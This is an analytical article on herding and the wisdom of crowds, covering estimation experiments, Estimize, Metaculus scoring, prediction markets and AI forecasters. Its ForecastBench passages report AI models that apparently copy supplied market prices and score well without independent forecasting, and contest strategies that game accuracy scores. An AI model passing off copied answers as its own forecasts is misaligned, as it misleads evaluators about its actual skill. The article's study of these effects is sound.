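| Person at 120 is central | 105, 112.5, 108.75 | 108.75 | 8.75 |
| Person at 105 is central | 97.5, 105, 112.5 | 105 | 5 |
| Person at 90 is central | 101.25, 97.5, 105 | 101.25 | 1.25 |

The best central figure here is the person at 90, even though their error is twice that of the person at 105, who is the most accurate. The person at 90 happens to err in the opposite direction from the group, while the person at 105 leaves the average where it was.

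It is unclear why accurate people held firm. They may have known more and realised it. If so, accurate people would not hold firm on questions where confident people tend to be wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a version of the Delphi method in which the group's final accuracy depended heavily on how likely people were to answer a question confidently but wrongly. People who had admitted they were undecided did most of the learning. When the confident members are wrong, undecided members have mostly bad answers to learn from, and the group can end up in the situation shown in the table's fourth row.

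Network structure does not explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no significant gain, since everyone in their averaged condition saw the same number and nobody held a central position. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2017 experiment, Becker (2018) argues from simulations that the Zurich study was too small to detect a gain. If so, the two experiments hardly conflict. In both, diversity fell sharply, individuals improved and group error fell a little, but only the larger experiment could distinguish the fall in group error from chance. The comparison is less certain because the mismatch between the two averages in Zurich could have produced a small gain by itself.

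### When first guesses are lopsided

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names centralisation, meaning how unequally influence is spread, as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. In the same year, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argued that the network's effect cannot be judged without looking at people's first guesses. They describe the group's final estimate with a simple formula:

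final estimate = ω × central person's first answer + (1 − ω) × average of all first answers

At ω = 0 everyone has equal influence, and at ω = 1 the central person decides alone. Almaatouq and colleagues ask how often a group with a randomly chosen central person gets closer to the truth than one whose members have equal influence.

Suppose the truth is 100, nine people answer 100 and a tenth answers 1,100. The simple average is 200. If ω is one third and the central person is one of the nine, the final estimate is about 167. A central figure therefore improves the estimate nine times out of ten, because the wild guess has pulled the average much further from the truth than a typical person's answer. When the guesses are only mildly spread and tend to be too low, equal influence works better in the model.

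However, a network that wins more often can still have a larger average squared error. In the tenth case, the central person is the one who answered 1,100, and the final estimate is 500. Over all ten possible choices of central person, the average squared error is 20,000, twice that of the simple average. In general, picking the central person by chance raises the average squared error because it makes the estimate more variable without changing its average. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of networks depends on how one measures error. In this example, the median would have been exactly right without giving anyone special influence.

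To test the model, they reanalysed four published experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. For most of the 54 questions, the first answers fitted a lopsided curve (a log-normal distribution) better than a symmetrical bell curve. The more lopsided the first answers were, the more likely a group was to improve after interacting. Centralised influence was associated with smaller errors when the first answers were lopsided and larger errors when they were symmetrical.

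This helps to reconcile the earlier results. The same network can help on one question and do harm on another, so studies that ask different mixtures of questions can reach different overall conclusions without either being wrong. Becker and colleagues, for instance, used counts and prices in six of their trials and percentages in the other seven, and only the counts and prices produced a consistent skew. Almaatouq and colleagues also assume that interaction always makes influence somewhat unequal, because some people are more persuasive or harder to persuade. By that definition, even the equal networks of 2017 became slightly centralised when accurate members held firm.

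But the model gives central influence to a random person, whereas the equal networks improved because more accurate people had more influence. It therefore doesn't explain when accurate people will hold firm, which matters a great deal if a group can't tell in advance who they are. The shape of the first guesses is a practical measure because a group can calculate it without knowing the true answer, but for the same reason the group can't tell from it whether the average is too high or too low. Researchers also didn't randomly assign how lopsided the guesses would be, so the questions with lopsided guesses may also have been harder or less familiar. The analysis covers only estimates of quantities that cannot be negative.

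*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* repeated the basic comparison in 2026 with language models, which estimated from photographs how many plastic disks were in a glass jar. It found that seeing other answers made the estimates somewhat more accurate, and that deliberation improved them much further. The average of 12 estimates that groups of models had agreed on was far more accurate than the average of 36 individual estimates. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports that several studies have found the same advantage when people deliberate in small groups. If the groups don't communicate, a mistake that one group agrees on cannot spread to the others, and averaging can still cancel part of it.

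## Earnings and event forecasters who can see the consensus

Professional and hobby forecasters decide for themselves when to answer and whether to look at the consensus first, whereas people in the estimation experiments answered when told to and saw only what the experimenter showed them. Many forecasters also care about a reputation or a prize. Estimize offers unusually good evidence on how these differences affect the consensus, because the site logged who had looked at it and later hid it from randomly chosen users.

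### What Estimize users saw

Estimize opened in 2011 as a site where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. About a third of the users that Da and Huang studied were financial professionals, and the rest included students and people working in other industries. Each upcoming earnings release had a page showing the company's past earnings, the consensus of Wall Street analysts, the current Estimize consensus and every user's forecast.

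Da and Huang analysed 2,147 earnings releases from March 2012 to March 2015, each with at least ten forecasts. They used the site's logs to determine whether a user had viewed the page for more than five seconds before forecasting. In an average release, 36% of the forecasts came after such a view.

To measure herding, the researchers compared each forecaster's error with the distance between the forecast and the consensus at the time. Suppose a forecast is most accurate when it gives the forecaster's private estimate a weight of h and the consensus a weight of 1 − h, but the forecaster gives the private estimate a weight of k. Then the error is, on average, a fraction 1 − h/k of the distance from the consensus. This fraction was 0.42 for users who had not opened the page, which implies that they gave their private estimates about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their own forecasts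 most accurate. For users who had opened it, the fraction was 0.15, which implies about 1.2 times that weight.

Looking at the consensus made individual forecasts more accurate, by 0.3 to 0.7 cents a share depending on whether the comparison allows for differences between users. But when Da and Huang averaged the forecasts made with and without looking separately for each earnings release, the average of those made without looking was closer to the actual earnings 59% of the time. The forecasts made without looking were individually less accurate in 54% of releases and more diverse in 59%.

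Some of that advantage may arise because forecasts made without looking at the consensus outnumbered the others by almost two to one. Users also chose whether to look, and those with little information of their own may have been the most eager to do so. Da and Huang estimate that the consensus would be 3.8 cents less accurate if everybody looked than if nobody did, a large difference given the median error of 3 cents. However, in 99% of releases, no more than about 76% of forecasts were made after looking, so the estimate describes a situation that hardly ever occurred.

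Viewing the consensus also helped early errors persist. When the early forecasts for a release were too high or too low, the late ones were more likely to err in the same direction if more of the late forecasters had opened the page. People relied on the consensus even more when many influential users, meaning those whose forecasts others often viewed, had already forecast. In Da and Huang's analysis, accuracy didn't predict a user's influence, although elsewhere they describe influential users as more accurate on average. When influential users forecast above the consensus on days when the company's shares did badly, the final consensus tended to be less accurate.

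### The blind experiment

In the second and third quarters of 2015, Estimize and the two researchers chose companies and users at random. When a chosen user opened a chosen company's page, it showed the Wall Street consensus but hid the current Estimize consensus and everyone else's forecasts. The user could then make a blind forecast, and immediately afterwards the full page appeared and the user could revise it.

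Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest one in time from a user who could see everything, and dropped pairs more than 24 hours apart. They kept the 103 releases with at least 15 pairs. Both averages for a release contained the same number of forecasts, so neither had an advantage from size. The two sets of forecasters were also similar. In each set, 27% were professionals, and the sets' past errors averaged 11.1 and 11.5 cents. Blind users were more likely than others to submit a forecast once they had opened the page, so hiding the consensus didn't discourage people from forecasting.

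Individual blind forecasts were less accurate by about 0.2 cents, but their average was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of the 103 releases. For 13 releases in a pilot round, Da and Huang also compared the blind forecasts with the same users' revised ones. The blind average was closer in ten releases, the revised average in two, and they tied in one. Revising made the individual forecasts more accurate in ten of the 13 releases but less diverse in all except the tie.

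Because of these results, Estimize began in November 2015 to hide other people's forecasts from each user until they had submitted their own. For the same companies, its consensus beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% of the time afterwards.

### How far to trust the result

If the blind and ordinary averages were equally accurate, the blind one would still win at least 62 of 103 comparisons about 2% of the time. Da and Huang give a probability below 0.01%, which cannot come from counting wins alone. Even the 2% figure assumes that the releases are independent tests, although some of the same people probably forecast several companies in the same season.

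They also checked each release by leaving out one user at a time and seeing whether the winner changed. The blind average had 58 significant wins by this test, and the ordinary average had 38. But the test only shows that the result did not depend on any single user, and a very small lead can pass it.

Several leads in the pilot were indeed very small:

| Pilot release | Error of blind average (cents) | Error of revised average (cents) |
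|---|---|---|
| Apple | 7.44 | 7.45 |
| Facebook | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| Ford | 3.42 | 3.92 |
| Goldman Sachs | 166.82 | 168.12 |
| Gilead | 53.41 | 50.47 |
| Mean of all 13 | 22.94 | 22.94 |

The blind average's ten wins total 3.2 cents, as do its two losses, and nearly all of the lost amount came from Gilead. The blind average therefore won more often, but its error was no smaller on average. This also reduces the apparent conflict with Becker and colleagues' finding that, in equal networks, the group's average improved after people saw one another's answers and revised their own.

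The comparison before and after November 2015 covers far more releases, but nobody assigned companies to the old or new system at random. Comparing Estimize with Wall Street accounts for quarters in which everyone's earnings forecasts were unusually good or bad, but not for Wall Street's forecasts getting worse or Estimize attracting better users. The improvement was smaller for companies with more than 30 forecasts, from 62.4% to 66.7%, and could be due to chance. The article also gives two end dates for the later period, October 2016 in the text and February 2016 in a note to the table.

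Hiding its own consensus probably helped Estimize, but the experiment gives little evidence of how much. The blind forecasts also weren't independent, because everyone could still see the Wall Street consensus, and any error in it could affect every forecast.

### Reputation and prizes

In the cases so far, people herded because they were trying to be accurate. A forecaster may also have reasons to publish a number other than their best guess.

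One reason forecasters may herd is to protect their reputations. In a model that David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published in 1990, able managers tend to receive the same information and less able ones receive noise. Employers can't observe ability, so they judge managers partly by whether their decisions match. A manager who copies a colleague looks able if both are right. If both are wrong, they share the blame, because misleading information could have fooled two able people. The second manager may therefore copy the first despite having information that favors a different choice. People in an urn cascade copy because they think the others are probably right, but a manager in this model may copy others while expecting them to be wrong.

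Prizes can push forecasters away from the consensus. If only the most accurate forecaster wins, someone who forecasts near the consensus has to beat many close rivals, while someone further out has fewer. In 2006, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen analysed both the wish to seem well informed and the wish to win a contest.

When the members of a group share information, the group can do better if they don't all report their honest best guesses. Suppose ten forecasters all know a public estimate, such as the Wall Street consensus, whose error has a variance of 1, and each also has a private estimate with an independent error of the same variance. An honest forecaster should give the two estimates equal weight. The table shows the results if all ten choose some other weight.

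| Weight on private estimate | One forecaster's error variance | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (playing safe) | 0.625 | 0.569 |
| 50% (honest best guess) | 0.500 | 0.275 |
| 80% (standing apart) | 0.680 | 0.104 |
| 91% (best for the average) | 0.835 | 0.091 |
| 150% (exaggerating) | 2.500 | 0.475 |

The private errors largely cancel in the average, but the error in the public estimate doesn't, because all ten forecasts share it. The average therefore improves when people give the public estimate less weight than would make their own forecasts most accurate. But in the last row, forecasters overshoot their private estimates to get away from the public one, and the average is worse than with honest forecasts.

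In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues showed that forecasters in such a contest exaggerate their private information, and that the average of their strategic forecasts can be more accurate than the average of honest ones. For the same reason, Da and Huang think overconfident users may have improved the Estimize consensus.

Estimize gives forecasters a reason to depart from the consensus, because its points rise steeply for forecasts that beat Wall Street by a wide margin. It also penalises bold forecasts that turn out wrong, and it keeps the exact formula secret. Da and Huang found that in a small set of releases with fewer than 15 contributors, the forecasts of users who could see the consensus were sometimes more spread out than those of blind users, as would be expected if some users were avoiding the crowd. Blind forecasting prevents both copying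 and deliberate avoidance, because forecasters can't react to a number they haven't seen.

Contests can have worse effects when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and ten yes-or-no questions all depend on who wins. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and has a squared error of 0.25 on every question. A forecaster who answers as if one candidate were certain to win has an error of 0 on every question half the time and 1 the other half. That forecaster's average error is 0.5, twice the honest forecaster's, but he or she will beat any number of honest rivals half the time.

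In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that tests of AI forecasters reward this strategy too. They quote the winner of a contest about events in 2022, who said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. Such gambles can cancel out when forecasts are averaged if contestants back different candidates, but if they all back the favourite, the average becomes overconfident.

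### How Metaculus deals with copying

Metaculus is a website where people give probabilities for future events. It publishes a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus hides this number for a while after a question opens, explaining that the first forecasts might otherwise have too much influence on later ones. Users who want to avoid the number for longer can hide it in their settings.

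A second reason, given in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, is that forecasters could get decent scores just by always copying the Community Prediction. One such score is the Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of the other forecasters. A log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened.

Suppose three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90%, and a fourth copies their median of 70%. The copier's Peer score is about +3 if the event happens and about +20 if it doesn't. Both scores are positive because a logarithmic score falls more for a confident mistake than it rises for a confident success. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so the people who supplied the information lose, in total, the points the copier gains.

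Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open and counts the time before someone's first forecast as zero, so someone who waits to copy the Community Prediction scores zero while it is hidden. The site also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one moment, normally when the Community Prediction appears. Forecasters can't earn a spot score at that moment by copying it. In a reply to a reader of *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores*, the site acknowledged that constant copying would earn a high score on its other main measure, which compares forecasts with chance, but said that hiding the prediction at first reduces the problem somewhat.

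Tournament rules create a different incentive. Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked contestants by their total Peer score and divided the prize money in proportion to the square of that total, so someone with twice the score gets four times the money. Negative totals earn nothing. Metaculus says that squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question, and that honest forecasting is still essentially the best strategy if there are enough independent questions. But questions aren't independent if many of them depend on one election. With the other contestants' scores held roughly fixed, an even chance of 0 or 200 points then wins about twice as much prize money on average as a certain 100.

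If later forecasters on Metaculus mostly copied the median, the forecasts should bunch together as more people joined. In a sample of yes-or-no questions lasting up to a year, the middle half of the forecasts spanned about 22 percentage points after four people had answered and 21 points after 32 had. The median also became more accurate.

This is evidence against herding that grows over time, but a steady amount of herding could go undetected. If a constant fraction of people copied from the start, the spread of forecasts would be narrower throughout but wouldn't shrink over time. News that arrives while a question is open can also spread forecasts out and hide some copying. Users also seem to choose the exact median unusually often, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five.

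### Teams that share reasons

The Good Judgment Project's results seem to point the opposite way from Estimize's. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran the project in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone or in online teams whose members could share information and discuss their reasoning. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that team members were more accurate than those who worked alone. The project also put its most accurate forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams together, which improved accuracy further.

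The teams' greater individual accuracy is consistent with the Estimize results, because Estimize users were also more accurate individually when they could see the consensus. But the teams, like Delphi groups, exchanged reasons as well as numbers, and this can improve the group's answer too.

Suppose two people start from even odds on an event. Each finds a different piece of evidence that triples the odds, so both forecast 75%, and their average is also 75%. If they share what they found, they can raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If they had instead read the same article, 75% would still be right. Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't tell these cases apart, but the forecasters can by talking to each other.

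Estimize's page showed numbers without reasons, so a user who moved towards the consensus couldn't tell whether it reflected new evidence or the same facts counted again.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that crowds of superforecasters are most accurate when they work in teams. The company sells such forecasts, so it has an interest in the claim. The article is about ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasters in which the superforecasters did not work in teams.

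### AI forecasters that receive the crowd's number

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests forecasters on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and sites such as Metaculus. For these questions, forecasters normally receive the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. ForecastBench converts this into an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

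ForecastBench has run its baseline models on the same questions with and without the crowd's forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum author, reports that the models typically scored 51.5 without the forecast and 68.1 with it. Submitting the crowd's forecast unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all the models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the crowd, and their own adjustments made the crowd's forecast worse.

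Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions by 11 August 2026, 442 did significantly worse than the market prices they could have copied. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest to beating the market were a system from the company Cassi AI and the median forecast of the superforecasters, who had also received the market prices.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, though overall it was statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters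 for the autumn of 2026.

A forecaster can score well on market questions by copying the market price. Good Judgment quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of it.

Here too, agreement alone doesn't prove copying. *Beyond Brier* points out that the Brier score can't distinguish a forecaster who reports the market price from one who reasons independently to the same number. Dominus likewise warns that a forecast close to the price shows nothing about how a system produced it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that nobody has explored whether the top systems are forecasting independently or merely combining market prices.

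Running the same system with and without the price, as ForecastBench does with its own models, helps to answer this, provided the system can't find the price online in the run without it. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring AI systems on how much they improve on the crowd, which would allow the systems to see the price. This measure is also better for anyone who wants to add an AI forecast to a group's average, because a copied price adds no information and counts the market twice.

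### AI forecasts that add to the price

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, that does seem to add something to the consensus. The system runs a language model ten times on each question, and each run searches the news separately and gives a probability. Another copy of the model, the supervisor, then reads the ten answers and looks for disagreements. A formula then moves the result further from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities that are too close to it.

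On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.118, and a simple average of ten runs had 0.114. By the rule from the first section, the diversity of the runs was only about 0.004, so averaging couldn't help much. Much of the remaining error was common to all the runs, either because they shared a mistake or because nobody could have known the outcome.

Showing the ten answers to a supervisor made the forecasts less accurate unless the supervisor could look for new evidence. A supervisor that only read the answers and their reasoning scored 0.117, worse than the simple average of the answers, because it gave unusual opinions too much weight. A supervisor that could also search the news to settle disagreements scored 0.113. It changed the simple average only when it was highly confident that the change was an improvement.

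The researchers also tested what happens when the system receives the market price, using 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets:

| Forecast | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without news search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with news search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Market price alone | – | 0.096 |

When the model adjusted the market price without news, it made the forecast less accurate, as ForecastBench's own models did. It improved on the price only when it had news, which gave it information from outside the market. The test's 76 questions are too few to measure that improvement precisely.

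A harder test used 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, drawn from 322 heavily traded markets at five dates each. The market beat the AI system, scoring 0.111 to the AI's 0.126 (lower is better). A combination of the two that gave the market about two thirds of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone.

These scores also show roughly how much the forecasts differed. The weighted average of the two separate scores is 0.116, so disagreement must have lowered the mixture's score by about 0.01. For a reduction that large, the AI's forecasts must typically have been about 21 percentage points away from the price, which rules out simple copying.

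The events had already happened when the system searched for news about them, so some searches may have revealed the answers. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the forecast date. Even a few leaked answers could make the system's forecasts seem to contain information the market lacked. Removing suspicious forecasts changed the score on ForecastBench by less than 1%, but that result may not apply to the heavily traded markets, which were a different set of questions.

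A live test in August 2025 avoided this problem because the outcomes were still unknown, and the researchers also hid market prices from the system. On 1,750 questions that were still open, its forecasts were typically about 23 points from the market price, close to the distance in the earlier test. On the 64 questions that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI matches superforecasters, considers the report the most careful of those it examined, but notes that 64 questions are too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

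## Prediction market traders who learn from the price

Traders in a prediction market can see the price, which is the group's current answer, before they trade. The market prices that ForecastBench gives to AI systems come from such traders. Trading in these markets resembles the urn game, where people guess in turn, except that following the crowd becomes more expensive as more people do it.

### How a price becomes a probability

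A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance values the contract at 70 cents, its average payout, and expects to gain by buying it for less or selling it for more. Traders who don't own the contract can bet against the event by buying the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. People therefore read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability.

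Treating the market price as a probability is only approximate, because traders dislike risk and those with more money can move the price further. It still works well in practice. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that on Manifold, a site where any user can open a market, events priced at around 40% have happened about 40% of the time.

Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone at a price set by a formula, so a buyer doesn't have to wait for a seller. In the simplest version, the program holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, and the price of a yes share is n/(n + y). Suppose it holds 100 of each, so the price is 0.50, and someone spends $10 on yes shares. The program turns the $10 into ten new shares of each kind, adds them to its stock, then gives the buyer enough yes shares to return y × n to 10,000. The buyer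 gets 19.1 shares at an average of 52 cents each, and the price rises to 0.55. A trader who cares only about expected profit, and has enough money, keeps buying until the price equals their own estimate of the probability.

### Why a moving price stops simple cascades

In 1998, Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky took the theory behind the urn game and added a price that responds to every trade. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The traders act one at a time, once each. After each trade, a market maker updates the price by Bayes' rule.

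| Trader | Price before | Own signal | Own estimate | Trade | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | good | 0.70 | buys | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.70 | good | 0.845 | buys | 0.845 |
| Third | 0.845 | good | 0.927 | buys | 0.927 |
| Third | 0.845 | bad | 0.70 | sells | 0.70 |

The two games differ in the last row. The third trader has a bad signal but has seen two purchases, so they still think the event is more likely than not. If the contract always cost 50 cents, they would buy it whatever their signal was, and a cascade would begin. But the contract now costs 84.5 cents and they think it is worth 70, so they sell. Everyone can tell from the sale that the signal was bad, and the price falls to 70 cents.

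The same reasoning applies at any price. The price already reflects everything that earlier trades revealed, so a good signal puts a trader's estimate above it and a bad signal puts the estimate below it, and every trade reveals the trader's signal. Past prices also don't help predict the next move. From 0.845, the price rises to 0.927 with a probability of 64% and falls to 0.70 with a probability of 36%, so the average next price is still 0.845.

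The argument depends on traders and the market maker being uncertain only about whether the event will happen. Suppose the market maker also doesn't know whether there has been any news. There is a 10% chance that news has arrived, in which case every trader knows it has and gets a signal that is right 70% of the time. Otherwise the event still has an even chance, and people buy or sell at random. After two purchases, a trader who knows about the news and has a bad signal thinks the contract is worth 0.70, but the market maker thinks the purchases were probably random and has raised the price only to 0.54. The trader therefore buys against their own signal, and so do the traders who come next.

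This herd breaks up without outside help. Each further purchase makes the market maker more confident that there has been news, and after six purchases the price reaches 0.73, at which a seventh trader with a bad signal would sell. Avery and Zemsky found that such herding need not distort prices much, because the market maker allows for it. When the quality of traders' information is also uncertain, herding can cause serious mispricing for a short time. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* gives the general condition that herding becomes possible when signals are "non-monotonic". The bad signal in the example is non-monotonic because it put the trader's estimate below the price at first and above it later.

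*Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2004) states that a permanent cascade cannot form even in these cases, with one exception identified by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino in 2001. If people also have other reasons to trade, such as insuring themselves against a loss, those reasons can outweigh a weak signal, and nobody can then infer anything about the signal from their trades.

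### What traders did in the laboratory

Drehmann and colleagues tested the simple theory online in 2002 with more than 6,400 people, including 267 consultants from McKinsey. In groups that usually had 20 members, participants chose in turn between two assets, only one of which would pay out. Each had a private tip of known reliability and could see how the price had moved. A computer set the price as if everyone followed their own tip.

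People did not herd. In three of the four versions that the researchers checked for imitation, a run of identical choices just before someone's turn did not make that person more likely to choose the same asset. But people also followed their own tips less often than the theory predicts. In the market, following the tip was always right if others did the same, yet only about two thirds of people did so when they had to choose one of the assets. When they could also decline to trade, 19% declined, although this was never the best choice in theory. In comparison games without a price, a larger share, about 75%, followed their tip, often when they should have copied others.

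Many of those who ignored their tips were contrarians, who bet against both their own information and the market. People whose tip favoured an asset chose it about 85% of the time when its price was low, but only about half the time when its price was high. This can be reasonable if they suspect that earlier traders' mistakes pushed the price too far. When people had to choose an asset, contrarians made a profit on average at extreme prices. But doubts about others cannot fully explain the behaviour, because only 65% chose correctly even in a version where everyone could see all the earlier tips and nobody had to trust anyone else's reasoning.

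In the urn game, refusing to follow the crowd helped later players because it added a draw to the record. In the market, a contrarian trade hurts later traders because the market maker treats it as evidence of a tip the trader never had. If 65% of people follow a tip that is right 60% of the time and the rest go against it, their trades point the right way only 53% of the time. As this would predict, prices in the experiment moved too little. In the version where traders could not decline to trade, only a quarter of groups finished within 20% of the price that all the tips together would have justified.

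Cipriani and Guarino ran a similar experiment slightly earlier, with groups of 12 and tips that were right 70% of the time. Drehmann and colleagues report that 65% of decisions in that experiment agreed with the theory and that people did not trade 22% of the time. Having participants instead of a computer set the price made no significant difference.

### A market where the price stood still

The conditions in these experiments favored the theory, because traders acted one at a time and the market maker knew how to interpret each trade. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022) removed both features in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*. Eight students traded an asset that would pay either $1 or nothing, with equal probability. They used a double auction, in which anyone can offer to buy or sell at any time and a trade happens when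 someone accepts an offer. Nobody could see who was trading.

Each market had nine periods of 90 seconds. Before each period after the first, the experimenters drew a chip from an urn like those in the guessing game. The urn held mostly red chips if the asset would pay and mostly black if it wouldn't. In the main version, they showed each chip to only one trader, a different one each time.

Prices in this version settled at a level that had almost nothing to do with the asset's value. The level ranged from about 40 cents to about 89 cents across sessions and often carried over into the next market, despite its new asset and new draws. By the final period, an asset worth 10 cents more traded, on average, for less than 1 cent more. The researchers also varied how many traders saw each chip and whether the chips came out one at a time or all together before the second period. The table shows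 the correlation between the average price in the last period and the value that all eight chips implied.

| Traders who saw each chip | One chip per period | All chips at once |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Four of the eight | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| All eight | 0.86 | 0.93 |

In an earlier version of the study, *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2011) also showed each chip to two traders. This did not help get the information into the price, apparently because two traders were not enough competition.

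The researchers call the frozen prices "informational price cascades", but this was not an information cascade in the usual sense, because many traders used their private information. Everyone began with five shares. Those who saw a red chip finished with 5.9 on average, and those who saw a black chip with 4.1. Informed traders could trade without moving the price because so many uninformed people were trading at the same time. About three quarters of the first trades in each period were between two people who had not seen the latest chip. Even when the informed trader took part, fewer than half of the trades would have revealed the chip's colour to someone who knew who was trading. An outsider who saw a period open with a higher price could see only a 10% to 15% chance that the trade reflected good news.

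The correlation of 0.14 is a rough estimate, because there were only 24 markets of this kind in eight sessions and price levels carried over between them. But the contrast with the other versions is large, and it shows that a flexible price is not enough to prevent a cascade-like failure. Other people must also be able to tell which trades contain information.

### Who pays for the information?

In the examples so far, traders received their signals for free. In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz considered what happens when traders have to pay for information. If the price always reflected everything that anyone had found out, a trader who merely looked at the price would do as well as one who paid for research, so nobody would have a reason to pay. But if nobody did any research, the price would contain no information, and a single person who did some could make a profit. Since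 neither situation can last, they concluded that prices can reveal only part of what informed traders know, leaving those traders just enough profit to cover the cost of their research.

In the earlier example, suppose each person trades one share at the current price. A signal that is right 70% of the time earns a trader 20 cents on average when the price is 0.50, about 10 cents at 0.845, and only 2.5 cents at 0.967, which the price reaches when purchases outnumber sales by four. If a signal costs 5 cents, people stop buying signals at 0.967. The price then stays there, even though another hundred signals would almost settle the question, and about one time in thirty it favors the wrong outcome. A trading fee of 5 cents would also stop trade at that price, because one more signal would change a trader's estimate by at most about 4 cents.

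Informed traders can still profit if other people trade for reasons unrelated to information and lose money to them, or if a sponsor pays for the information directly. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes a sponsored market built for AI traders. Someone who moves the price from p to q earns 100 × (ln q − ln p) pounds if the event happens, and 100 × (ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p)) pounds if it doesn't. A trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70 gains £34 or loses £51, for an average gain of about £8 if 70% is the true chance. If traders together move the price from 0.50 to certainty and are right, the sponsor pays them £69 in total, however many trades it takes. Traders therefore earn money only by improving on the current price, and one who agrees with it earns nothing. The Metaculus Peer score, by contrast, rewards people for copying the median when others do worse.

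Experimental prices seem to reveal only part of what traders know. Galanis cites a 2021 analysis of 664 experimental markets by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth, who estimated that prices contained almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. The cost of acquiring information cannot fully explain this, since traders in Shachat and Srinivasan's markets received their information for free and prices still did not reflect it.

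### Two coins and one contract

Traders can learn nothing from a price even when information is free and everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. A contract pays $1 if the coins match. Whichever side each person sees, the other coin has an even chance of matching it, so both value the contract at 50 cents. If the price starts there, neither wants to trade and the price never changes, even though they could work out exactly what the contract is worth by combining what they saw.

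Suppose instead that the contract pays only if both coins are heads, and that the price starts at 0.25. If the first trader sees tails, he knows the contract is worthless and pushes the price to 0. If he sees heads, he pushes it to 0.50. The second trader can tell from the price what the first one saw. He leaves the price alone if it is 0. If it is 0.50, he moves it to 1 if he sees heads and to 0 if he sees tails.

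Economists call the second contract separable and the first non-separable. In Galanis's informal definition, a contract is non-separable if there is some set of starting beliefs and some price at which every trader's own estimate equals the price, whatever they have seen, while the contract's true value is still uncertain. Nobody then has a reason to trade, so the price can't move towards the truth. With a separable contract, as long as the value is uncertain, at least one trader has information that makes the current price look wrong.

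Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that if a contract is separable and traders are fully rational, the price eventually reaches the value that their combined information implies. This holds for any starting price and in any equilibrium, even if traders try to mislead one another for later profit. If the contract is not separable, the price may never reach that value with some starting beliefs.

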